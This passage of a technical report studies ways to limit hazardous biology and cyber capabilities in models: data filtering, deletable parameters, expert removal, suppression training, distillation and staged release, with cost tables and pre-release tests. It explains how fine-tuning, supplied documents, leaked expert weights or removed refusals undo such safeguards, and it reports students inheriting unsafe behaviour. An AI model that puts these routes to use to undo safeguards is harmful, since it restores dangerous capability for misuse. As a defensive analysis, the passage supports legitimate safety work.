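A developer can also combine the interventions by training a small model on filtered data. Fine-tuning can restore what a filter removed, but in the protein experiments it only brought models to about the level of unfiltered ones of the same size, so size roughly limits how much capability an attacker can recover. The filter adds a margin of safety if the small model would fail the hazardous task even without it, but if the model would otherwise succeed, the filter protects only until someone reverses its effect.

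This combination still leaves the public with a weak model, and filtering did little in the smallest protein models. Developers who want to release a large model need a different approach. Several newer methods address weaknesses of filtering: the documents it misses, how easily it can be undone, and the loss to legitimate users.

### Storing hazardous knowledge where it can be deleted

Hazardous text that a filter misses can affect the whole model during training. Shilov and colleagues assume that some of this text will get through, and they try to control where the model stores what it learns from it. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves a small part of the model for hazardous knowledge and deletes that part after training.

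A gradient is the adjustment that training calculates for each parameter after a batch of text. Masking sets some of these adjustments to zero, so the parameters concerned stay as they were. The main experiment used a small model trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the forget domain. The reserved part made up about 2% of each layer. The treatment of each article depended on its label:

| Training text | Parameters in use | Parameters that change |
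|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All | Reserved part only |
| Labelled as another subject | All except the reserved part | All except the reserved part |
| Unlabelled | All | All |

Training on labelled biology articles can therefore change only the reserved part. The model also trains on other subjects with that part switched off, so it learns to work without it. After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero.

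Shilov and colleagues compared this with a weak filter for biology alone and a strict one that also covered related sciences. They expressed each result as a compute penalty, which is how much less training compute, as a percentage, an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Biology | Related sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
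| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

The filters improved general knowledge, which appears as a negative penalty, because the filtered models used the freed training time for additional general articles. A 95% penalty corresponds to a 20-fold compute slowdown, and a 99% penalty to a 100-fold slowdown. The 100-fold figure is less certain because the unfiltered models used for comparison covered only a 56-fold range of compute.

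At any given loss on other subjects, masking produced a higher biology loss than either filter. But it needed more compute to reach that loss on other subjects, and the finished model was clearly worse at medicine and chemistry than the weakly filtered one. A developer with accurate labels might reasonably prefer the weak filter.

Masking has a stronger advantage when labels are missing. In the experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, Shilov and colleagues left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. Only about 0.7% of the unlabelled Spanish had therefore leaked into the rest of the model, whereas a filter would have let all of it through.

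The explanation seems to be that the reserved part becomes good at Spanish early, so later Spanish text mostly adjusts that part even without a label. Leakage also fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. But Spanish has its own vocabulary and grammar, which probably makes it easier to separate from English than virology is from the rest of biology.

Deletion withstood fine-tuning about as well as filtering. Restoring the Wikipedia model's biology knowledge took 92 million tokens of fine-tuning, the same as with the strict filter. A model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on the topic to be forgotten, needed only 13 million. All these results are loss measurements on very small models, and the researchers expect deletion to share filtering's weakness when a user pastes hazardous information into the prompt.

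### One module for each subject

Roland and colleagues extended the idea to several subjects at once. Their method, GRAM, gives every layer a small module for each restricted subject. Virology text always trains the virology module, but in the main experiment it updated the shared parameters only half the time. General text trains the shared parameters, occasionally with a random module switched on so that the model learns to work with or without it.

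Their 800-million-parameter model had a module for each of its four specialised subjects. With different modules switched on, it performed about as well as five models trained separately on filtered data, but used only as much training compute as one of them. The modules also worked in combination, so a single training run with four modules provides 2⁴ = 16 combinations of subjects.

When half of the data had no labels, the model without the relevant module matched the loss an ordinary model reached after 60% of its training, compared with 85% for filtering. This is a clear improvement, but still a compute slowdown of only about 1.7 times. Neither method would give much protection if a developer had missed half of the virology data.

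GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, even after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens from each removed subject. That is a small attack, and the researchers expect that more data or compute would recover some of the removed knowledge. They also do not know whether later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

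A simpler alternative that did almost as well was to train a model on general data only, then train a separate small add-on, called an adapter, on each restricted subject. The adapters matched filtering when the labels were complete, but they generally interfered with each other when used together and gave no advantage when labels were missing.

### Removing experts from a finished model

Both of these methods require the developer to plan before pretraining. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, October 2026) introduced REX, which works on a finished mixture-of-experts model. In each layer of such a model, a router chooses a few small networks, called experts, for each token.

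REX first finds the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, and adds copies of eight of them to each layer. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, and the model processes general text without them. Extra penalties train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. The developer then deletes the copies and uses a light version of RMU to remove any remaining hazardous capability.

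The researchers tested three open-weight models, including Qwen3.5 with 35 billion parameters. The table shows their accuracy on the WMDP biology questions.

| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| Copies removed | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| Copies removed, then cleaned up | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Fine-tuned with the copies attached, which are then removed | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |
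| Fine-tuned after the copies are gone | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |

Jin, Ma and colleagues emphasise the fourth row, where REX kept scores lower than any usable unlearning method they tested. But only the developer can fine-tune a model this way, because the public never receives the copies. For an open-weight release, the last row is more relevant. Fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, with the life-science material removed, returned two of the three models to almost exactly the score they had before the cleanup. A deliberate attacker would use hazardous data and could expect to recover more. The cleanup therefore seems as fragile as other unlearning. Removing the copies has a lasting but much smaller effect.

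Performance declined mainly in biology and medicine. Qwen3.5's MMLU score fell from 82.4% to 77.2%. Across the three models, ten biology and health subjects accounted for 57% to 75% of the decline, although they make up only 15% of the questions. On those subjects, the cleaned-up Intern-S2 scored 68.2%, compared with 85.8% for a version that received only the cleanup.

### Training against the hazardous subject

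Filtering leaves a model ignorant but able to learn quickly. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to make it a slow learner as well. They removed the most medical documents from a web corpus, amounting to 20% of its tokens, and then used some of the removed text to train the model in the wrong direction. In simplified form, the two kinds of training step are

ordinary step: θ ← θ − η × gradient of the loss on filtered text

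suppression step: θ ← θ + *c* × η × gradient of the loss on medical text

where θ stands for the parameters, η for the size of an ordinary step and *c* for the strength of suppression. The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting medical text. One suppression step followed every 50 ordinary ones, which gave the model time to repair damage to other subjects.

Glarou and Jaggi then fine-tuned the models on PubMed papers until they predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

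| Parameters | Tokens needed after filtering alone | Tokens needed after filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million | 0.39 million | 3.1 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4.1 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 13.5 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20.4 |

The ratio grew with model size, even though the largest model received weaker suppression. Filtering individual tokens without suppression raised the requirement at that size to only 0.23 million.

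The side effects were moderate. Compared with an unfiltered model, the largest suppressed model's loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 4.09, more than three times the rise of 1.27 with filtering alone. On biology questions the rise was 0.59, about a third more than the 0.44 with filtering alone, and on other subjects it was 0.16 against 0.03.

A twentyfold increase sounds like a strong defence, but the starting point was tiny. Fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens takes

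6 × 1.03 billion × 2.09 million ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁶ operations

or 0.013 exaFLOPs. At the prices in the protein study, that is about four cents. The amount of text is also small, perhaps a few hundred full-length papers. Matching the loss did not restore everything, however. The suppressed models were still worse than the filtered ones at medical questions when fine-tuning ended, well after they had caught up on PubMed.

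Medicine is a convenient stand-in for a real hazard because even small models learn a measurable amount of it, but it also offers plenty of text to train against, whereas a developer may have only a few thousand documents on a dangerous pathogen. Useful virology is also probably closer to hazardous virology than general biology is to medicine, so the side effects could be worse. If the classifier wrongly flags a vaccine review, the developer may withhold it and also train the model against its contents. Glarou and Jaggi did not vary the classifier's accuracy, and they pretrained each model with only one random seed.

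### Distilling from a filtered or unlearned model

A developer who already has a large unfiltered model may not want to repeat pretraining. Unlearning is a quick alternative, but it is easy to reverse. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote et al., 2025) found that distillation can make it harder to reverse.

Researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on equal amounts of English and Korean, then used standard unlearning methods to suppress its Korean. Next, they trained a second model, starting from random parameters, to reproduce the first model's predictions after unlearning. The second model relearned Korean much more slowly than the first, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never seen Korean.

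Starting with a fresh model was essential. When Lee and colleagues instead trained the original bilingual model to imitate an English-only one, its outputs matched almost perfectly, but it still relearned Korean quickly. The knowledge had stayed in its parameters without affecting its answers.

To save compute, they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

starting parameters = (1 − α) × suppressed parameters + α × β × random noise

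The copy is almost intact when α is near 0, and little of it remains as α approaches 1. More damage takes more compute to repair but makes relearning slower. At its strongest, this method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

The results on hazardous knowledge were weaker. When the researchers applied the method to Google's Gemma-2-2B, it slowed relearning on the WMDP questions but lowered the model's MMLU score by 4.88%. Some other methods offered a similar trade-off. The researchers had repaired the damaged model with text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data, and they expect developers with more compute to do better.

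The students in these experiments were the same size as their teachers, so the experiments did not measure distillation combined with a smaller model. Distilling into a smaller student should add the effects of a smaller model. A student can also lose properties of its teacher that the developer does not check. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) cites earlier findings that students differ from their teachers in robustness, in how well their confidence matches their accuracy, and in which requests they refuse, even when their main test scores match.

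Unwanted knowledge and behaviour can also pass to the student. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) found, using artificial datasets, that students could pick up memorised facts missing from their own training examples, because the teacher's probabilities for wrong answers carried traces of them. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), filtering the training examples did not stop a student from picking up its teacher's unsafe behaviour, which rose by 34.3 percentage points in one setting. A developer should therefore remove the hazardous knowledge from the teacher rather than rely on filtering its answers.

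Developers can also distil from a small, cautious model into a more capable one. In *Can Native Safety Travel?*, Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a teacher whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as safe explanations and refusals before pretraining. The teacher and student each had 1.7 billion parameters, but the student had ordinary pretraining. Fine-tuning on school mathematics raised the rate of compliance with harmful requests by 5.00 points in the student and 11.58 points in a model with ordinary safety training. The student averaged 48.20% on general tests, compared with the teacher's 27.42%.

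These results are about willingness to help, not knowledge. Shang and colleagues report that the approach also makes unlearning more robust. But the student starts from parameters that already hold the knowledge, and Lee and colleagues found that imitation failed in that situation.

### Releasing two versions

All of these methods still deprive legitimate users of some useful capabilities. A developer can reduce that loss by releasing a restricted version to the public and offering a full one to vetted users, such as vaccine researchers.

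This can make a stricter filter easier to justify. In the earlier invented example, the strictest filter discarded 22% of benign biology and medicine. That would be hard to justify if everyone had to use the resulting model, but less so if the people who most need the material can apply for the full version. The loss then falls on those who cannot get approval, such as students and small laboratories, and on hospitals that must run a model on their own computers, unless the developer trusts them with the full weights.

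The simplest way to make two versions is to train two models. If both are large, this doubles the cost of training. Training a small filtered model to publish and a large unfiltered one to keep behind an API costs only slightly more than training the large model alone. The public version is then weaker at everything, but this approach needs no new technique.

Deletable parameters let a developer get both versions from one run, though the full version may be less capable. With the settings that removed biology best, the full model of Shilov and colleagues was only as good at biology as an unfiltered model trained with 15% of the compute. Looser masking reduced this compute penalty from 85% to 30%, but it removed biology slightly less thoroughly than filtering did. REX kept the full version closer to normal performance. After fine-tuning, its full versions scored within 2.3 to 6.0 points of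 the original models on the WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions.

This arrangement also creates a small file worth stealing. In Qwen3.5, putting the removed experts back raised the cleaned-up model's WMDP biology score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Those experts make up about 3% of the model's experts. If they leaked, anyone with the public version could restore most of the missing capability without any training. The full version also needs the usual safeguards, since a vetted user may misuse it or lose control of their account.

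A developer that keeps its model closed could vary access by request instead. Rauba, Seputis and colleagues (2026), in *No More, No Less*, replace a model's large tables of parameters with products of two thinner ones:

*W*(*g*) = *B*(*g*) × *A*(*g*)

Here *B*(*g*) is the first *g* columns of one table and *A*(*g*) is the first *g* rows of the other. Lowering *g* leaves the model with fewer computations it can use, much like making it smaller for a single request, and the provider can raise *g* again for a trusted user or a harder question. Rauba and colleagues report that they could also weaken chosen abilities with limited damage to others. The method offers no protection once the weights are public, because anyone can then set *g* to its maximum.

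## Making the choice: a procedure with three worked cases

Once a developer has estimated what each size and each filter would remove and cost, it faces a constrained choice. Among the models that are safe enough to release, it wants the one that loses least on ordinary tasks:

choose size *s* and filter *f* to minimise *B*(*s*, *f*), subject to *H*(*s*, *f*) ≤ *L*

*B*, the benign loss, is how much worse the model does on legitimate tasks than the best model the developer could have trained. *H* is the chance that someone completes the hazardous task with the model's help, and *L* is the highest *H* the developer will accept. *f* can be "no filter", so the candidates include small unfiltered models as well as filtered models of any size.

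| Quantity | What the developer can measure | What it must estimate or decide |
|---|---|---|
| Benign loss, *B* | Finished models' scores on ordinary tests | Scores of models it has not trained, and how much each use matters |
| Hazard, *H* | Proxy scores, before and after trial attacks | Success at the real task, and under attacks nobody has tried |
| Limit, *L* | Nothing | How much risk is tolerable |
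| Money and time | Chip-hours used by past runs | Chip-hours for the planned run, and the cost of delay |

An estimate of *H* has to account for whatever users can do to the model after release. *Deep Ignorance* acknowledges that attack tests like its own give only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. A developer should therefore compare the limit with the top of its estimated range for *H*, not the middle.

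The next table uses invented numbers and a limit of 10%. It assumes that fine-tuning brings a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one of the same size, as it roughly did for proteins.

| Candidate | Benign loss | Hazard as released | Hazard after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, unfiltered | 0 points | 40% | 45% |
| Large, filtered | 1 point | 4% | 45% |
| Small, unfiltered | 12 points | 8% | 9% |
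| Small, filtered | 13 points | 2% | 9% |

A developer that keeps the weights private should choose the large filtered model. If the weights will be public, only the small models pass. The unfiltered one is slightly more useful, but the filter could still be worth losing one more point because it would stop people who don't bother to fine-tune. If the limit were 5%, the developer could not publish the weights of any of the four models.

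Each strictness setting of a filter is a separate candidate. For their main results, Rathi and Radford used the setting with the best F1 score. Under the constrained choice, the rule is instead to use the loosest filter that keeps the hazard below the limit. For a very dangerous task, that filter may be much stricter than the one with the best F1 score.

### Five questions

A developer can rule out many candidates before training anything by answering five questions in order.

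1. Which ability is binding? If it is specialist knowledge, filtering is favoured because it can reduce that knowledge and leave most other abilities intact. If it is reasoning, a smaller model is favoured because the developer cannot filter out everything that teaches reasoning. The smaller model must not have had extra reasoning training that makes up for its size.
2. Is the relevant data concentrated and separable? If it comes from a few sources and looks unlike harmless text, filtering is favoured. If it is scattered, or legitimate users need most of it, a filter will either miss too much or remove too much, which favours a smaller model.
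3. Is pretraining still ahead? If so, both options are open. If not, filtering means paying for pretraining again, which favours releasing a smaller sibling.
4. Will the weights be public? If so, a smaller model gains an advantage, because an attacker can restore filtered knowledge by fine-tuning but can't cheaply turn a small model into a large one.
5. Will the model have search, or will users paste in documents? If so, filtering protects less, because the missing facts can return through the prompt. A smaller model can use the same documents, but weaker reasoning may still limit what it does with them.

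The answers to the questions about ability and data show whether a filter can work at all, and the answers about weights and search show how easily someone could get around it. The sequence is based on separate experiments, and nobody appears to have tested it as a whole.

The demand scales can provide an estimate of the effect of search. Zhou and colleagues suggest using their profiles to explore what would happen if a model's ability rose or a task's demand fell. In the earlier invented example, the small model had an 18% chance of success on a task that required knowledge at level 5. If a good document reduced that requirement to level 3, the chance would rise to 62%.

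*Deep Ignorance* offers some reassurance by pointing out that someone who can find the hazardous documents by searching could read them without the model, so the model adds less. This argument is more convincing for an expert than for a novice, who may need the model to explain the documents. The paper also suggests that the provider of a closed model could take advantage of this weakness of filtering by connecting the filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted users only.

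### A 7B open-weight assistant and pathogen knowledge

Suppose a developer is planning an open-weight assistant with about 7 billion parameters and wants it to fail at troubleshooting the virus experiment. The user is a novice without a collection of relevant papers, and the developer's profiles show that knowledge is the ability that limits performance on this task. Pretraining has not begun.

The models in *Deep Ignorance* are close to this case. Training one took about 15,632 H100 hours, or five days on 128 chips. All prices below assume $4 an hour, as Maiwald and colleagues did.

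To get a similar reduction from size alone, the developer could train an unfiltered model 5.5 times smaller. That ratio comes from the earlier calculation for document filtering in medicine, so applying it to pathogens and a larger model is a guess.

| | Filter the 6.9B model | Train an unfiltered 1.3B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction | 42–50% of the margin over guessing on multiple-choice questions; at least 84% on cloze questions (calculated from published scores) | Similar average loss on the hazardous subject (estimated) |
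| Benign loss | At most half a point on the average of four general tests (published) | About 12 points on obscure facts (estimated) |
| Money | $62,500 for training and $11,500 for filtering (calculated) | $11,400 (calculated) |
| Time | 5 days for training and 1.5 days for filtering (published) | About 1 day on the same 128 chips (calculated) |
| What would reverse the choice | Attackers have the relevant documents, and the model can use them well enough to complete the task | Users need so few rare facts that the lower cost matters more |

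Filtering is the better choice here because it removes the binding ability and does little other damage. The extra cost of about $63,000 is small for most organisations that train their own models, though perhaps not for a university group. The whole *Deep Ignorance* project, which pretrained several models, ran under a $476,000 compute contract.

The filter used only 0.83% as many operations as the training run, but it ran for a day and a half on 80 chips. That is 2,880 chip-hours, or 18% as many as training used, presumably because the chips ran well below full speed for much of the filtering. A developer should therefore budget for chip rental hours as well as operations.

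Releasing the weights publicly weakens the case for filtering but does not necessarily reverse it. A 7B model is already fairly small, so even after an attacker restores the facts, it may reason too poorly to diagnose the failed experiment. The developer has to check this by testing the model with the facts supplied. If the model succeeds too often in that test, filtering cannot keep it within the limit, and the developer needs a smaller model or a closed release.

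The developer could also apply circuit breaking to the filtered model. In *Deep Ignorance*, combining the two defences worked better across the range of attacks than either alone, though the combination also failed when attackers used fine-tuning and documents together. Adding circuit breaking helped particularly against prompts that included 16 worked questions and answers, which filtering alone resisted less well.

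### A coding model and software exploitation

The second developer is training an open-weight coding model and does not want it to turn software flaws into working attacks. Filtering looks much less promising here. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) say Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to exploit flaws. They attribute this ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and say the same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws.

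This is a developer's account of its own model, not a controlled experiment. Nobody appears to have removed security material from a strong coding model's training data and then measured how well the model could attack software. The claim that a filter would do little is therefore an inference, but the developer can hardly remove ordinary code from a coding model's training data.

The evidence on size is better. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested open-weight Qwen models on known flaws in real programs. Each model was given a program's source code and a description of the flaw, and succeeded if it produced an input that crashed the flawed version but not the repaired one. Producing such an input is an early step towards an attack, well short of taking control of a computer. Each model tried ten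 tasks three times, with up to two hours per attempt.

| Model | Six easier tasks, 18 runs | Four harder tasks, 12 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 4B | 14 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 9B | 12 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5, 27B | 17 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5, 35B (3B active) | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.6, 27B | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8, 27B, stored at 8 bits | 13 | 8 |

The Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion parameters had 14 successes on the easier tasks, compared with 17 for the 27-billion-parameter version. These tasks overstate what small models can do, since an empty file solved two of them. On the harder tasks, the small models never succeeded, but the 27B model of the same generation succeeded only once. Even with 12 independent runs, a model with a true success rate of 20% would have about a 7% chance of failing every time, so these results can't establish that a small model is below a strict limit.

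Newer models of the same size did much better on the harder tasks. Storing Qwen3.8's parameters at lower precision made it faster, so it could finish some tasks before the time limit that the full-precision version could not. A developer could therefore get different results with a longer limit.

García-Carrasco and colleagues also read records of individual runs. In almost all of them, including the failures, the model identified the faulty function and the right explanation. The failed runs fell short because the model could not turn that explanation into a working input, so even a failed run could save a skilled person some work.

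The next table compares training a 27B model on filtered data with training a 4B model on unfiltered data. It uses invented figures of 5 trillion training tokens and 1,000 chips, and the same chip efficiency as the protein study.

| | Filter the 27B model | Train an unfiltered 4B model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction | 5% fewer successes (invented) | 22% fewer successes overall, 14 against 18 of 30 (calculated from published results) |
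| Benign loss | 1% fewer coding tasks completed (invented) | About 13 points on obscure facts (estimated); 15% fewer coding tasks completed (invented) |
| Money | $2.7 million for training and $0.1 million for filtering (calculated) | $0.4 million (calculated) |
| Time | 28 days for training and 1 day for filtering (calculated) | 4 days (calculated) |
| What would reverse the choice | The attack depends on rare techniques that a filter can isolate | Attackers can fine-tune the small model to do as well as the large one |

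The smaller model reduces the hazard more, but a 22% reduction would not satisfy a strict limit. The smaller model is the better choice if the developer is mainly worried about long attacks that the model carries out on its own, since small models seem to have the most trouble with harder tasks. If even help with a single step is unacceptable, neither intervention is enough, and the developer should keep the weights private and control access.

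Security training could remove even this partial protection. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports that a specially trained 4B model beat much larger general models, including DeepSeek-V3, on questions about cyber threats. Those questions test knowledge more than the ability to attack. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) tested models on hacking competitions, which are closer to the hazard, and found that models with the same starting point could perform very differently depending on their later training. Attackers can add security training themselves, so a developer that publishes a 4B model should judge it by what it can do after that training.

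### A protein model and viral sequences

The third developer wants a 3B protein model that is weak on viruses, whose proteins are easy to separate from the rest of the training data.

The settings that Maiwald and colleagues published make it possible to estimate the price of training. With 3 billion parameters and 315 billion tokens,

6 × 3 billion × 315 billion ≈ 5.7 × 10²¹ operations

At their assumed 34% of an H100's peak speed, this takes about 4,700 chip-hours, or $19,000. The comparison below assumes a hypothetical cluster of 64 chips and uses the unfiltered model of about 70 million parameters that roughly matches the filtered one on viral mutations.

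| | Filter the 3B model | Train an unfiltered 70M model |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard reduction | Viral mutation score lower by 0.124 (published) | About the same (estimated) |
| Benign loss | About 1% of the non-viral improvement from scale (published) | About 64% of that improvement (estimated) |
| Money | $19,000 (calculated), plus a small amount for filtering | $440 (calculated) |
| Time | 3 days (calculated) | Under 2 hours (calculated) |
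| What would reverse the choice | The weights become public while the viral sequences remain easy to obtain | Attackers cannot obtain the sequences, so they cannot undo the filter |

For a closed model, filtering is clearly better. A third test in the study, long-range contact prediction, supports this. It uses a model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of a protein chain touch when the chain folds. Filtering lowered the 3B model's precision by 2.80 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.60 points on other proteins.

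A narrower filter could spare more legitimate research. At 650 million parameters, removing only the virus families that infect humans cut 0.11% of the sequences and raised viral loss by 0.102. Removing all viral proteins and proteins that resemble them cut 4.8% and raised it by 0.161. The narrow filter had almost two thirds of the effect while removing about a fortieth as much data. Most of the damage was to the families it removed, so someone studying viruses that infect bacteria would probably prefer it. Maiwald and colleagues did not test the narrow filter at 3 billion parameters, where wider filters may have a larger advantage.

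If the weights are public, an attacker can spend less than $80 to undo the filtering in a model that cost the developer $19,000. Restoring the viral ability slightly worsens the model's predictions for other proteins, but not by enough to deter anyone. The restored model is also useful for further work. After Maiwald and colleagues trained it on laboratory data for both viral and non-viral proteins, it scored within 0.001 of the unfiltered model on new viral experiments.

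If the weights are public, the 70M model may be the only one of the two that stays below the limit, but few researchers would want a model that weak. A closed release with vetted access is probably better for both safety and science. However, the developer can't yet set *L* as a viral score, because no benchmark links those scores to risk.

Filtering could last if access to the sequences were controlled. The models needed data from a virus family to predict it well, so an attacker without that data would have trouble restoring the ability. Such control could matter for new, unpublished laboratory data, but most existing sequences are already public. Some other protein models look up related sequences while making predictions, which may bypass a filter much as search does for a language model.

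### When the danger appears after pretraining

A developer may finish a large unfiltered model and only then discover that it can do the hazardous task. Whether to retrain depends mainly on scale. The table applies the $4 rate to the protein model, the *Deep Ignorance* models and OpenAI's gpt-oss models.

| Large model | Retrain it on filtered data | Train a new smaller model | Release a smaller sibling that already exists |
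|---|---|---|---|
| Protein model, 3B | $19,000 | $440 for 70M | No training cost |
| Language model, 6.9B | $74,000 | $11,400 for 1.3B | No training cost |
| gpt-oss-120b | $8.4 million | About $0.9 million for gpt-oss-20b | No training cost |

The gpt-oss figure for retraining does not include filtering, and every option requires new safety tests. For a new model, the developer must also repeat later training, such as teaching it to follow instructions. The protein developer can retrain so cheaply that having already finished pretraining hardly matters, but it matters a great deal for the largest developers, whose systems cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

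Retraining is worthwhile financially if

*v* × (*m* − *d*) > *C*

where *v* is how much more the filtered large model is worth each month than the smaller sibling, *m* is the number of months before newer models replace both, *d* is the delay in months, and *C* is the cost of retraining. Suppose the models will be useful for six months and retraining takes one. The developer of gpt-oss-120b would need the large model to be worth at least $1.7 million a month more than the sibling. If retraining cost $300 million, the difference would have to be $60 million a month.

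If the sibling meets the limit, the developer can release it while retraining the large model, so that users have a model in the meantime.

Retraining on filtered data makes sense only if the filter would remove the dangerous ability, and Claude Mythos Preview shows why it might not. In an experiment on flaws in the Firefox browser, the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits. This increase would have been hard to predict from Opus 4.6's results before training, and if the ability came from general gains in coding and reasoning, there was no obvious set of documents to remove afterwards.

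Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The model's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons for not releasing it generally, according to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic instead released the weaker Opus 4.7, which resembles releasing a sibling in that it avoided retraining the stronger model.

How much users lose also depends on what else they could use. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026), Opus 4.7 beat its predecessor and rival models from OpenAI and Google on several important benchmarks. Most customers therefore got a better model than they had, even though Anthropic held back its best one.

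## Testing the chosen model before release

Many of the estimates behind the choice come from other models, other subjects or smaller scales. The developer can replace some of these estimates with measurements once it has a finished candidate. Four tests show whether the choice worked. They measure the model's knowledge of the hazard, its remaining knowledge of neighbouring subjects, what it can do with documents or search, and what it can do after determined fine-tuning. The tests that need the fewest resources come first, so that the developer can reject a bad candidate early.

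The next table adds rows with documents to the earlier example, in which the developer will accept at most a 10% chance that someone completes the hazardous task. All the rows are invented.

| Chance of completing the task | Large, filtered model | Small, unfiltered model |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 4% | 8% |
| With relevant documents supplied | 32% | 15% |
| After fine-tuning | 45% | 9% |
| After fine-tuning, with documents | 48% | 17% |

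Although the small model looked safe enough to publish before this test, it fails when users supply documents. The developer would therefore need an even smaller model or a closed release.

### What the model knows about the hazard

Besides using a multiple-choice proxy such as WMDP, the developer should ask open-ended questions of a copy of the model with its refusals removed. OpenAI's released gpt-oss model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them. After Wallace and colleagues removed the refusals and trained the model further, it scored above the human expert baseline of 20%.

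Wallace and colleagues also wrote a test that closely resembles the failed virus experiment. Biologists with PhDs wrote out unpublished laboratory procedures that they had used themselves. For each of 52 procedures, they described three mistakes and their results, and the model had to work out what had gone wrong. Because the procedures could not be found online, a model could not simply recall the answers.

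Some newer tests reduce the chance of guessing correctly but still don't require written answers. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, gives models four to ten statements per question and awards credit only for selecting all the correct ones and no others. A model that picks a set at random has a 1 in 15 chance of being right with four statements and a 1 in 1,023 chance with ten.

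Developers also need enough attempts to rule out a low success rate. If a model fails 29 independent attempts in a row, the developer can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 10%. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer would need 299 attempts without a success.

The developer should score each topic separately, because a single average can hide a high score on a dangerous topic. In the protein study, 926 of the 1,461 test sequences from viruses that infect humans were from retroviruses, and Maiwald and colleagues repeated their recovery measurements without the retroviruses.

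A filtered model fails this test if its score on any hazardous topic exceeds the limit. The developer should then search the remaining training data for that topic and tighten the filter before retraining. If a small model fails, the developer should try a smaller one or consider filtering.

OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss might have prompted such a review. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. After they removed the refusals from both models, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. They concluded that cutting the data had no substantial effect. The two models differed in other ways, so this was not a controlled comparison, but the result fits the earlier finding that halving the data has little effect on the learning of facts that are well above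 the threshold.

### What it still knows about neighbouring subjects

The second test measures performance in the subjects where an overly broad filter is most likely to reduce it, such as immunology, vaccine research and clinical medicine in the virus example. General benchmarks are too coarse to detect losses in these subjects.

The developer should look for a large drop in the hazard score and only a small drop in scores on related, harmless topics such as vaccines. If a filter lowers the hazard score by ten points and the vaccine score by eight, it has removed biology knowledge in general, and the developer should go back and loosen the threshold or filter by passage. If a smaller model would lose no more vaccine knowledge than the filtered one, the filter has lost its main advantage.

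The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam, a 501-billion-parameter open-weight model from the American company Reflection AI, with 12 other open-weight models on SecureBio's tests. Beam's scores show how a pair of tests can separate the two kinds of knowledge.

| Subject | Beam | Human expert reference | Beam's rank among 13 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% | 8th |
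| Advanced biology problems | 37.9% | 14% | 8th |
| Practical virology | 52.0% | 21.1% | Joint 3rd |
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61.0% | 31% | 1st |

A successful virology filter should do the opposite, making a model rank well in general biology and poorly on pathogens. Beam's lead on pathogens was small, with five models within one percentage point, so its exact rank means little. But all 13 models, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the expert reference on that test.

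The developer should also check whether the model still answers harmless questions. Beam answered 97.2% of the benign biology prompts in BioTIER and refused 64.6% of the high-risk ones. A filtered model that refused many of the benign prompts would need new refusal training and possibly a narrower filter.

### What it can do with documents or search

Search weakens both interventions in the same way, because documents can supply facts the model never learned. Small models used documents this way in the tests by Jin, Clement and colleagues, and filtered models did so in *Deep Ignorance*.

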